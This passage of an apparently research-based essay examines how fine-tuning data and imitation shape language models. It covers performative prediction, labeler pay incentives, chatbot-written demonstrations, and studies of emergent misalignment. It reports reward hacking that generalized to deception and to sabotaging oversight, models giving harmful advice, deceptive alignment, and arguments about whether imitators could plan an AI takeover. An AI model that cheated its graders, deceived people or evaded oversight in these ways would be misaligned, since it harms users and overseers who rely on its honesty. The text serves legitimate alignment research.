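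Developers of current agents fine-tune them in filtered rounds. *CUA-Master* (2026) repeatedly fine-tunes computer-use agents on action sequences that have passed verification. Each round starts from the same base checkpoint and trains on the verified sequences from all rounds so far. The training switches to explicit RL only after these rounds, with rewards based on whether the task succeeded.

Restarting from the same checkpoint slows the drift but does not remove the earlier models' influence, which survives in the data. If the persuasion example used pooled data, with each round adding the same number of kept answers, the persuasive share would be 60, 65 and 67 percent after the first, second and third rounds, instead of 60, 69 and 77. When a verifier checks whether a file was really saved, developers mostly want such a drift. The risk is that some action sequences pass the check without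 doing the task.

### Repeated rounds and choosing between models

Even without a grader, a deployed model can affect its next dataset. People read its answers, some pick up its claims or style, and the company later collects demonstrations from those people. Researchers call this performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a loop in which developers optimize a model and the data then shift in response to its deployment.

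Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, distinguishes two kinds of model that such a loop might produce. A performatively stable model does not change with retraining, because it already fits the data its own deployment produces better than any other model would. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data its own deployment produces. With the painter drafts, the stable model is at 70/30 and the optimal one at about 90/10. If developers start from 90/10 and retrain on each new batch of edited answers, the model goes to 80/20, then 75/25, then 72.5/27.5, and so on toward 70/30.

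Hardt explains why this happens. Suppose deploying a model *h* makes the average outcome α*f*\* + β*h*, where *f*\* is a "stable signal" that the model doesn't affect. Retraining without regularization then multiplies the gap between the model and α*f*\*/(1 − β) by β each round, so the model converges to that limit if β is between −1 and 1. In the painter example, the stable signal comes from the labelers who still look things up, and β is one half. If every labeler approved every draft, there would be no stable signal, and a model that always answered "Bruges" would be retrained only on examples with that answer. Repeated SFT can therefore preserve a model's influence indefinitely without selecting for it.

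Developers can end up selecting for influence when they choose between models by their performance after deployment. Suppose the company trains several versions, gives each its own group of labelers, and keeps the version with the lowest loss on the answers those labelers record. A version at 90/10 would beat one at 70/30, with a loss of 0.54 against 0.61. Every version learned by ordinary log loss, but the comparison includes the effect of each version's drafts on its labelers. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) finds a similar pattern in theory, where minimizing loss on the data that a predictor itself induces can favor more biased predictors or push the average outcome toward an extreme. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists this kind of selection among the ways a model could come to make self-fulfilling predictions even though no gradient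 runs through the predictions' effects.

Krueger and colleagues tested such selection in 2020 with population-based training, which trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. In one test, the learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so its best prediction for both was zero. But whenever it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first was no longer random at the next step. The learner could therefore make the next step easier to predict by accepting a larger error now. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this, but large populations under population-based training often did.

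In another test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gained it half a point immediately but lost it a full point at the next step. The researchers set the agent to care only about the current step, so it should always have defected. Ordinary training produced defectors, while population-based training often produced agents that cooperated with their future selves. Removing the outer selection loop did not guarantee defection for every learning algorithm. Without it, Q-learning agents still cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three runs out of five, apparently because an agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so its estimates credited the current move with the reward from the previous one.

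As a remedy, the researchers tried context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that no learner benefits from its own earlier influence. This brought failures in both tests close to the level of ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. In that simulation, population-based training made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, it caused more of this drift than ordinary training did at the same level of accuracy.

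These experiments show that selection can reveal an incentive that gradient descent leaves hidden, but they give little idea of how strong the effect would be in a large language model. They used very small models in environments built to contain the incentive, and population-based training selects far more often than a company choosing between a few releases a year. Later work has mostly extended the theory. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports the underlying shift in language models, where a model that summarized its own summaries kept changing its own later inputs. The researchers did not systematically measure how severe the shift was and did not test whether the model exploited it.

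| Procedure | Added edge | Possible incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT on recorded answers | None | None |
| Labelers edit the model's drafts | Draft → recorded answer | Write drafts that labelers approve or edit predictably |
| Developers commission demonstrations after reading the model's output | Output → next prompts and answers | Steer developers toward topics that are easy to predict |
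| On-policy training, with the gradient sent through the sampling | Token → later text → later scores | Steer the text, or the outside world, toward states with low loss |
| Cloning only the model's answers that pass a grader | Answer → verdict → next dataset | Write whatever passes, including answers that mislead the grader |
| Repeated SFT on data that the deployed model has influenced | Deployed answers → people → next dataset | Make people's future answers easier to predict; plain gradient updates usually leave this hidden |
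| Choosing between models by their results after deployment | Deployed answers → people → choice of model | Change people in ways that improve the measured results |

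## Does a copy of a goal-seeking demonstrator seek the same goal?

Even when training gives a model no reason to influence anyone, the people who wrote its demonstrations usually had their own reasons to do so, such as a labeler's pay. We can't tell from their answers alone whether a model that copies those answers also picks up their goals.

### Answers that pay

Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the payoff a demonstrator expects from answering prompt *x* with *y*. People don't always choose the answer that pays best, so a common model makes their choice random but tilts it toward higher payoffs:

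$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(u(x,y)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(u(x,y')/\tau\right)}$$

The constant τ, which has the same units as the payoff, sets how random the demonstrator's choice is. She nearly always picks the answer with the highest payoff when τ is very small, and picks almost at random when it is very large.

Suppose the labeler has found the painter in her catalogue and is choosing between "He was born in Ghent" and "He was probably born in Ghent". She earns $2 for each answer a reviewer accepts, and reviewers accept 90 percent of plain answers but only 50 percent of hedged ones. The plain answer therefore earns her $1.80 on average and the hedged one $1.00. If τ is $0.40, the odds favor the plain answer by exp(0.80/0.40), or about 7.4 to 1, so she writes it 88 percent of the time. A perfect clone does too, although nobody pays it and her pay appears in neither the dataset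 nor the loss.

The clone can match the labeler's probabilities without having stored the payoff. The log-odds between two answers equal the difference in their payoffs divided by τ, and the clone reproduces these log-odds exactly. But any set of nonzero probabilities *q* fits this formula if we define *u* as τ log *q*. Even a bent coin that lands heads 88 percent of the time fits it, with a higher "payoff" for heads than for tails. To tell a labeler who wants money from a clone that doesn't, we need to know what each would do if the payoffs changed.

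### Changing what an answer achieves

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Choosing right gets it the cheese 70 percent of the time. If someone reverses the odds for the cheese and the mouse learns of this, it will choose left and do just as well. A clone trained on records of the original mouse would keep choosing right and get the cheese only 30 percent of the time.

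The same thing happens if the company reverses its pay rule, so that reviewers accept 90 percent of hedged answers and 50 percent of plain ones. A labeler who hears about the change starts hedging 88 percent of the time, but the finished clone keeps writing the plain answer because its prompt hasn't changed. It would switch only if the company collected new demonstrations and retrained it. Kenton and colleagues similarly note that an existing thermostat would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but that designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say much the same of policies learned by RL, which generally stop adapting once training ends.

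Unlike a thermostat, a language model can be told about the change. Suppose the company runs several projects with different pay rules, and each prompt states the rule. The clone can use this information to lower its loss, either by memorizing which style goes with which rule or by learning that labelers write whatever earns the most. Testing it on a rule missing from the dataset would distinguish these possibilities. If the prompt states that reviewers now accept only answers that name a source, a clone that learned that labelers maximize their pay will start naming sources, and one that memorized styles probably won't.

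*Discovering Agents* also includes the reverse check, that a system which adapts to produce some effect should stop adapting once its actions no longer have that effect. We could tell the clone that the project pays for hedged answers but that everyone gets the full bonus whatever they write. A labeler who hedged only for the money would stop, while a clone with a habit tied to the words "pays for hedged answers" might keep hedging.

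A very good clone could pass both checks by predicting how a paid labeler would react. Whether the model wants money or predicts a person who does may not matter much to someone reading its answers, as long as the prompt keeps it in the labeler's role. The difference would matter more when the two lead to different answers, such as when the prompt no longer suggests a paid labeler.

### Would an imitator of a planner become a planner?

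*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) raises the concern that a model trained to imitate human decisions might become a planner with somewhat different aims, and could seek power or resources as a means to them. Predicting how people adapt may require something close to the reasoning they use. A flexible model that favors simple explanations should therefore learn a good approximation of the process behind their decisions, including planning, but we shouldn't expect it to learn that process exactly. For example, a person may plan over a limited period, and the AI may infer the same planning without the limit. The concern also applies to non-human demonstrators if their decisions look like long-term planning.

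Krueger was unsure how serious the problem is and listed reasons why it might not arise. The demonstrator may know things the model doesn't, so the model's best imitation could look very different from planning. The errors might be fairly harmless. Developers could also choose models that can't plan.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the most detailed reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans very badly, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate them well. They also rebut six opposing arguments, including Krueger's.

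Cohen and Hutter restate his argument as the claim that "achieve X optimally" is often simpler than "achieve X as a human would", so the model may learn the former and take over the world to achieve X. They answer that a predictor has to explain the whole dataset, and that assuming people act like people in most contexts and like perfect optimizers in a few would be cumbersome. They add that even very thorough human effort is easy to distinguish from taking over the world to make sure of success, and that if a small change to the model would make it predict better, training will probably make that change.

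This argument is convincing against a perfect optimizer, but Krueger's example is subtler, since his planner differs from the human only by a missing limit. We can estimate how much data it takes to tell the two apart. Suppose that leaving out the limit makes an explanation 20 bits shorter, which gives it an initial advantage of 13.9 nats. Suppose also that in some recorded situations, a planner with the limit would almost certainly do what the person did, while one without it would do so only 1 percent of the time. Each such record favors the limited planner by 4.6 nats, so four are enough to outweigh the initial advantage. People often pass up distant gains, and any large record of human behavior should contain far more than four examples.

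When no record distinguishes the two planners, the calculation favors the wrong one. No dataset shows what a person does after suddenly gaining the power to control everyone else. "No human has done this" is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, because no human has had the chance. The dispute is about how a model generalizes to situations unlike any in its data, which the training loss doesn't determine.

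Another of the six arguments, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a model able to simulate human planning must contain a planning routine, and that this routine will find that control over humans serves its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that the routine must be given a goal, a set of actions and a model of their effects, and that it only outputs a plan. A plan to manufacture computers by sending emails produces no computers unless something sends the emails. This is a good answer to the idea that a routine inside the model might escape. But in an agent that operates a computer, the surrounding software does send the emails. If the demonstrator was running a fraud, the imitator's plan could also be a fraud, and the software would carry it out.

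They also address deceptive alignment (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019), in which a goal-seeking part of the network imitates humans during training only so that it can pursue its goal later. They argue that such a part would have no reason to believe that the world continues after the next training update. It would also contribute nothing to the predictions except approval of what another part of the network had computed, so training would tend to repurpose its parameters. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's architecture.

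In the first of the other three arguments, a routine that directs the model's attention seizes resources to predict better. In the second, the model comes to treat alien intelligences as the source of its data. In the third, the model treats its situation as a story about an AI takeover. Cohen and Hutter reply to the third argument that a human author can write about a takeover but doesn't know how to carry one out.

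*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves an upper limit on how likely an imitator is to cause an event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted throughout. The imitator in this proof can ask the demonstrator what to do, though it does so less often over time, whereas a model trained by SFT has only the finished dataset. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that keeping an RL agent close to a purely predictive model does not reliably make it safe. Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation therefore doesn't cover a model that later goes through RL. It also gives no protection against a demonstrator who would have done the dangerous thing.

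### Training on bad demonstrations

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Some answers advised users to electrocute themselves, and some called for human eradication (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). In the eight questions selected for testing, 20 percent of answers were misaligned, but only 6 percent were on a wider set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance (Nadaf, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026). The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. It was strongest in GPT-4o and one coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct (*Re-Emergent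 Misalignment*, 2025).

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reproduced the result in GPT-4o and extended it to bad advice. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, the researchers generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Models trained on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, but models trained on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect was also easy to reverse, at least on their tests. After further fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1 percent of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned.

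Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to measure. Their paper, *School of Reward Hacks*, reports that hacking harmless tasks "generalizes to misaligned behavior". The generalization took a different form when Wang and colleagues trained a model by RL and it learned to cheat on real coding problems. The model scored 0 percent on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

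Demonstrations can have this effect without being harmful. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, had a model write increasingly wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. For example, a mild error puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extreme one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately. When they trained on the mathematics answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent at the mildest level to over 60 percent at the worst. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues, who found slightly more misalignment from subtle errors than from obvious ones. Part of the reason may be that Wang and colleagues counted absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them.

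Domingues and colleagues tested how general the effect is by fine-tuning eight open models on 13 datasets. Nearly every dataset had a harmless control with the same prompts. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, although it did make the models more discriminatory. The newest model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed on any dataset, perhaps because the fine-tuning method was applied to only some of its components. The researchers trained each model on each dataset only once, so individual results could be due to chance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect brittle. Misaligned models at first seemed to recover after a few good examples, but this apparent recovery was largely an artifact of response length.

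### A goal, a character or an association?

If the fine-tuned model had copied the goal of planting security flaws, it might plant them more cleverly, but that goal wouldn't explain why it praises dictators, since praising them doesn't make anyone's code less secure. A broader goal of harming people would explain both the flaws and the praise. The dataset doesn't show that goal directly, so the model would have to infer it from the code, along with the rest of the author's character.

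Suppose, using invented numbers, that before fine-tuning the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the author being malicious, and that a malicious author writes flawed code 80 percent of the time while a careful author does so 5 percent of the time. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds of malice by 16. After three examples the probability is about 80 percent, and this affects the model's answers on every subject, because a malicious author is malicious about other things too. If the request says that the code is for a security course, a careful author would also write flawed code, so the examples are no evidence of malice. SFT is not exact Bayesian inference, but this calculation does predict both the spread to other subjects and the effect of the security-course framing.

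Measurements of the networks' internal activity give this account some support. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into separate features. One feature, which responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They suggest that the base model learns many personas from its training text, and that fine-tuning strengthens the ones that make the bad answers more probable because this lowers the loss. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Question-and-answer pairs reliably caused misalignment, even though human-written documents with the same content did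 not. We would expect this if the model draws conclusions about whoever is answering.

Nadaf tested the account by having a 14-billion-parameter model read the same responses twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one. He took the difference in the model's activity to represent character. Blocking this difference throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking a random part of the activity of the same size had no effect. Adding the difference to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. However, blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior it was being trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn that behavior without becoming misaligned.

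Good conduct seems to spread in the same way. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model without safety training on just two topics, harassment and illegal activity, made it safer on topics that the researchers had removed from the data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught a model false versions of 12 news events, either by having it assert the falsehood or by describing a world in which it was true. The second method caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12. This result fits the same pattern, since a model may draw different conclusions about someone who believes the falsehood he states than about someone who is lying. The researchers themselves attribute the misalignment to an inconsistency between what the model says and what it still represents as true.

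Other findings look more like loose association than inference about intent. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, models trained on the security-course version gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent for models trained on plain insecure code. If the models were inferring intent, the first range should be lower. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted how aligned a fine-tuned model's answers to particular questions would be from how the model had processed those questions before fine-tuning. This suggests the spread of misalignment depends partly on existing similarities between prompts. The simpler explanation that fine-tuning wears away safety training fits less well, because Wang and colleagues got the same effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

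An inferred character explains the GPT-4o results best, and association probably accounts for much of the variation across questions and models. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because the evidence for each explanation comes from different models and data.

None of these fine-tuning experiments changed what the bad answers achieve, so none of them tests adaptation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) comes closest. It gives models different beliefs about what a grader rewards and measures whether their behavior changes to match. This distinguishes reward-seeking from a fixed habit of reward hacking, such as always skipping difficult tests. Two models became more sensitive to beliefs about the grader after RL training in which they learned to cheat by editing test files. That training rewarded success, so the result may not carry over to models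 that only imitated someone else's cheating.

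## What are paid demonstrators rewarded for writing?

The terms of a labeler's job affect the output of a model trained to imitate her. A company pays for what it can observe, mainly the finished answer, the time she logs and a reviewer's verdict. It is much harder for the company to tell whether she opened the museum catalogue.

### How companies buy demonstrations

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that labelers were told to make answers helpful, truthful and harmless, and that being helpful included not rambling. When these aims conflicted, labelers put helpfulness first in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

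The market has since grown much larger. AI developers now buy data from vendors, which recruit the workers and often don't tell them who the client is. Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers for a 2026 feature in The Verge, reports that around 30,000 professionals work through one vendor, Mercor, each week. On one Mercor project, hundreds of people wrote prompts, the ideal answer to each, and a detailed checklist (a rubric) of what makes an answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the results.

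Most of these workers earn an hourly rate, but time limits often make this closer to pay per task. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, contractors for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, say that their rate fell once they exceeded the time allotted for a task, and that on some projects they earned nothing if they didn't finish in time. Dzieza describes a retail expert whose target time per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Nearly every Mercor worker he interviewed said that demands rose and pay fell as projects went on, and that the company "offboarded" those who couldn't keep up.

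*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour. Of the 69 percent who had target times, more than half said these were often too short to do the task accurately. Only 14 percent found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, and 31 percent had been suspended. The respondents included raters and content moderators as well as writers, and the organizers recruited them through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. The survey is therefore better evidence that these conditions exist than of how common they are among people who write demonstrations.

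Working too fast can also be risky. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that reviewers on OpenAI projects watch for very quick work as a sign that a contractor has used a chatbot, which can get the contractor fired. Careful labelers and those who guess therefore both have a reason to finish in about the expected time.

### When checking doesn't pay

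Suppose the labeler with the painter question again earns $2 for each accepted answer. If she writes down the city she vaguely remembers, she needs 4 minutes, and reviewers reject 10 percent of such answers. If she looks him up, she needs 10 minutes, and her answer always passes. Her hourly earnings are

$$\frac{60}{4} \times 0.9 \times \$2 = \$27 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{60}{10} \times \$2 = \$12$$

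Checking would cut her income by more than half. She would earn the same either way only if reviewers rejected 60 percent of unchecked answers.

Her error rate can also be higher than the 10 percent rejection rate. Suppose 30 percent of her unchecked answers are wrong, and reviewers catch a third of the wrong ones and never reject a correct one. Out of 100 unchecked answers, 90 pass, and 20 of those are wrong. A model that perfectly imitates the accepted answers would therefore be wrong about 22 percent of the time.

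The threat of removal changes this calculation. At 15 unchecked answers an hour, she gets 1.5 rejections an hour, so she is better off checking if each rejection costs her more than $10 beyond the lost fee. If one rejection in 50 leads to removal, the job would have to be worth over $500 more to her than her next best option for checking to pay. Steady work at a good rate could plausibly be worth that much, but a project that may end within days is less likely to be.

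Hourly pay doesn't remove the problem if workers are paid only for the time allotted to each task. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that he might get five minutes to review a video, and that if he took ten, he would be paid for only five. At $14 an hour, taking ten minutes would cut his effective wage to $7 an hour.

### What the company can do about it

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The company (the principal) pays the labeler (the agent) but can't observe the labeler's effort. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) apply the standard model of this problem to language-model data in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*.

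The company moves first and announces a contract with a base payment *W*₀, a bonus *W*_b and a test. The labeler sees the contract and chooses her effort θ. For written demonstrations, the researchers assume that the quality of each answer varies randomly around θ, so more effort means better answers on average. The company then examines *n* of her answers, estimates θ from them, and pays the bonus if the estimate passes. If *G* is the value she places on money and *E* is what the effort costs her, she chooses θ to maximize

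$$G(W_0) + P(\text{pass} \mid \theta)\,\big[G(W_0 + W_b) - G(W_0)\big] - E(\theta)$$

More effort raises a demonstrator's chance of getting the bonus. She stops when the increase in that chance is no longer worth the extra effort.

With a fixed pass mark, checking more of her answers can lead her to put in less effort. Suppose reviewers score answers from 0 to 10, individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 around her average, and the pass mark is 7. The bonus is worth $10 to her, and an average of θ costs her θ²/10 dollars in effort. If the company checks 4 answers, luck matters a great deal, so she aims for an average of 8.3 and passes 91 percent of the time. If it checks 100, the result is more precise and she needs less margin for bad luck, so she can aim for 7.5 and pass 99 percent of the time. To keep her at 8.3, the company would have to raise the pass mark to about 7.9.

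This adjustment makes extra checks less useful. If the labeler's effort were fixed, the randomness in whether she gets the bonus would shrink exponentially with the number of checks. Liu and colleagues prove that when the company adjusts the contract to hold a strategic labeler at the desired effort, the randomness shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), and that no such contract can do better in general. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the randomness by only about 56 percent. Because labelers in the model dislike risk, the company has to compensate them for the remaining randomness.

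The theory leads to two recommendations for golden questions, which are test items with known answers that the company hides among the ordinary ones. They should have clear answers, or the company can't tell a careless labeler from one with a different opinion. They should also look like the other items, or labelers will make an effort only on the test items.

Liu and colleagues tried this with 90 workers on Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The workers chose the better of two answers and did not write any. Some golden questions were ordinary comparisons for which a trained reward model's predictions had especially high confidence. Others stated the answer in an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The researchers compared workers who got every golden question right with those who missed at least one, using their accuracy on the remaining items. The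 gap was larger when the golden questions were ordinary comparisons, so these are better at identifying careless workers. This result doesn't show that a bonus tied to them would make anyone more careful.

Golden questions are also a limited test of written answers. The painter's birthplace would be a poor golden question because the catalogues disagree. A company that follows the advice will test its labelers on facts that are easy to establish, and will learn little about what they do when a fact is doubtful or unavailable.

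### Length, format, tone and honesty about ignorance

The effect of these rules on length depends on how the company pays. A fixed price per accepted answer favors short answers, because spending a fifth minute on a four-minute answer is worthwhile only if it raises the acceptance rate by a quarter, for example from 72 to 90 percent. But labelers who are paid by the hour and have time left before the target lose no pay by adding sentences. Rubrics also favor longer answers if most criteria add points rather than subtract them, because another sentence might satisfy another criterion.

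Format is easier to predict. According to the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, AI companies want people who can judge whether text is clear, accurate and well structured. A reviewer can judge clarity and structure by reading the answer, but to judge accuracy she may have to repeat the labeler's search, often while being timed herself. Headings and tidy lists are therefore an easy way for a labeler to make an answer look good. An assured tone takes even less effort, since the labeler only has to leave out words like "probably", and it is rewarded if reviewers treat hedging as a sign that the labeler didn't finish the job.

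The rules give labelers much less reason to check facts, and monitoring can discourage it. Mercor's software prompted one of Dzieza's interviewees to confirm he was working if he went a few minutes without typing, and the company could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. Such a program might classify a labeler reading a museum catalogue as idle.

"I don't know" takes perhaps a minute to write, so if reviewers always accepted it, a labeler could earn $120 an hour without looking anything up. A company that can't tell an honest "I don't know" from a lazy one has a good reason to reject both. Checking whether the answer could be found would be better, but someone would have to do the search. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report a related change in rating work. Google used to encourage raters to pass along specialized content they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it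 told them to rate the parts they understood.

Most of these effects are inferences from the rules. Counting the words, lists and hedges in a set of demonstrations doesn't show whether the pay caused them. The survey measured what workers thought of their target times, not how many errors those times caused. The evidence about tone is better, but it comes from people judging text, not writing it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive model answers were and found that this skewed how many factual errors annotators noticed. Confident wrong answers therefore probably get past reviewers, but the study doesn't show how often paid demonstrators write them. A direct test would give similar labelers the same questions under different pay rules and check every answer.

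### Traces of individual annotators

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets of examples that crowdworkers had written in their own words. Models did better when they received the annotator's identifier along with the text, and they could learn to recognize the most productive annotators. They often did worse on examples by annotators who had contributed nothing to the training set. As the causal diagram of SFT predicts, the models gained from modeling the labeler, and part of their apparent skill at the task was skill at imitating particular people.

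One can also use annotators' identities to reduce the influence of careless ones. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, treat each recorded label as a mixture of what the model would predict and a random guess. If annotator *i* has expertise β_i between 0 and 1, and there are *K* possible labels, the probability of a recorded label *y* is

$$P(y \mid x, i) = \beta_i\, p_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - \beta_i}{K}$$

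Training adjusts the model and every β_i together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. It estimates each person's reliability only from how well their labels fit the patterns in the rest of the data.

Suppose the painter question is a choice between Ghent and Bruges, and the model currently gives Ghent a probability of 30 percent. Differentiating the logarithm of the mixture shows that a "Ghent" label has the same effect as in ordinary SFT, multiplied by the share of the label's probability that comes from the first term. For an annotator with an expertise of 0.9, that share is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.05), or 84 percent. For one with an expertise of 0.1, it is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.45), or 6 percent. The unreliable annotator's label therefore has little effect unless the model already gives her answer a high probability.

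The researchers tested REALM on text-classification data from real crowdworkers. In one dataset, on personal attacks among Wikipedia editors, workers' agreement with the reference labels ranged from 9 to 100 percent. On the three datasets where workers differed this widely, REALM beat the alternatives in all 12 configurations, by an average of 2.9 percentage points over the strongest one. These tests used only the best and worst workers from each pool, which should make good and bad workers easier to tell apart. The models were small by current standards, with at most 780 million parameters.

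REALM works only for tasks with a fixed set of labels, so it can't yet be used to assess written demonstrations. It would also have trouble with the incentives described above, because it assumes that unreliable people guess at random. If the pay rule leads every labeler to skip the search and repeat the same common mistake, their answers will agree, and nothing in the data will distinguish the mistake from the truth.

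### Experts, reviewers and small datasets

Many demonstrators work under better conditions than the $2 example assumes. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports that platforms such as Mercor recruit specialists for $100 an hour or more. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor's contractors call the pay excellent. An expert may also know the answer without looking it up, which removes much of the conflict between speed and accuracy.

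Higher pay alone wouldn't make checking worthwhile. At $20 per answer, the labeler would earn $270 an hour without checking and $120 with it, the same ratio as at $2. Higher pay helps if it makes the job much better than her alternatives, because she then has more to lose from rejections. This works only if reviewers can spot bad answers, and they may lack the expertise to do so. A former Outlier worker with business expertise told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without it had marked down their answer.

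Companies can also buy fewer answers and take more care over each one. Ghiasvand and colleagues cite *LIMA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that quality matters more than quantity in SFT. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully selected examples, and people preferred its answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written ones. This is good evidence that a developer doesn't need a huge volume of hurried work. It is weaker evidence of how to get careful work from paid labelers, since most of the 1,000 answers came from online forums and similar sites, and the researchers wrote many of the others.

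## What does a model inherit when its demonstrations were written by AI?

A labeler can answer the painter question fastest by pasting it into a chatbot. The dataset doesn't show whether she did that or opened the museum catalogue, so the company may be unknowingly training its model to imitate another model. Other developers train on chatbot answers deliberately, because they cost much less than answers written by people.

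### Labelers who use chatbots

The first estimate of secret chatbot use comes from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). Around 1 June 2023, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, $1 each to summarize the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They chose the task because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. The instructions did not mention AI. The researchers collected 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers.

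To find out which summaries came from a chatbot, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model to distinguish human text from ChatGPT's. They trained it on the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries people had written for a 2019 version of the task, along with 320 summaries ChatGPT produced when given the workers' instructions. The classifier was right on 99 percent of the texts held back for testing, or 97 percent when the test used abstracts it had not seen in training. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, detected only 6 of 10 ChatGPT summaries.

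The classifier gives each summary a probability of being AI-written. With a cutoff of 50 percent, 21 of the 46 summaries (46 percent) count as AI-written; with a cutoff of 98 percent, 15 (33 percent) do. The published range of 33 to 46 percent reflects only this choice of cutoff. Because the sample was so small, the confidence intervals around the two figures span 20 to 61 percent.

As a check, the researchers recorded the workers' keystrokes. Only five summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labeled all five as human-written. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since a classifier that wrongly flagged 30 percent of human texts would still label all five correctly about one time in six. Many workers pasted parts of the abstract, so pasting alone doesn't prove that a worker used AI. However, of the 13 pasted summaries that shared less than a tenth of their text with the abstract,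 the stricter cutoff classed 10 as AI-written.

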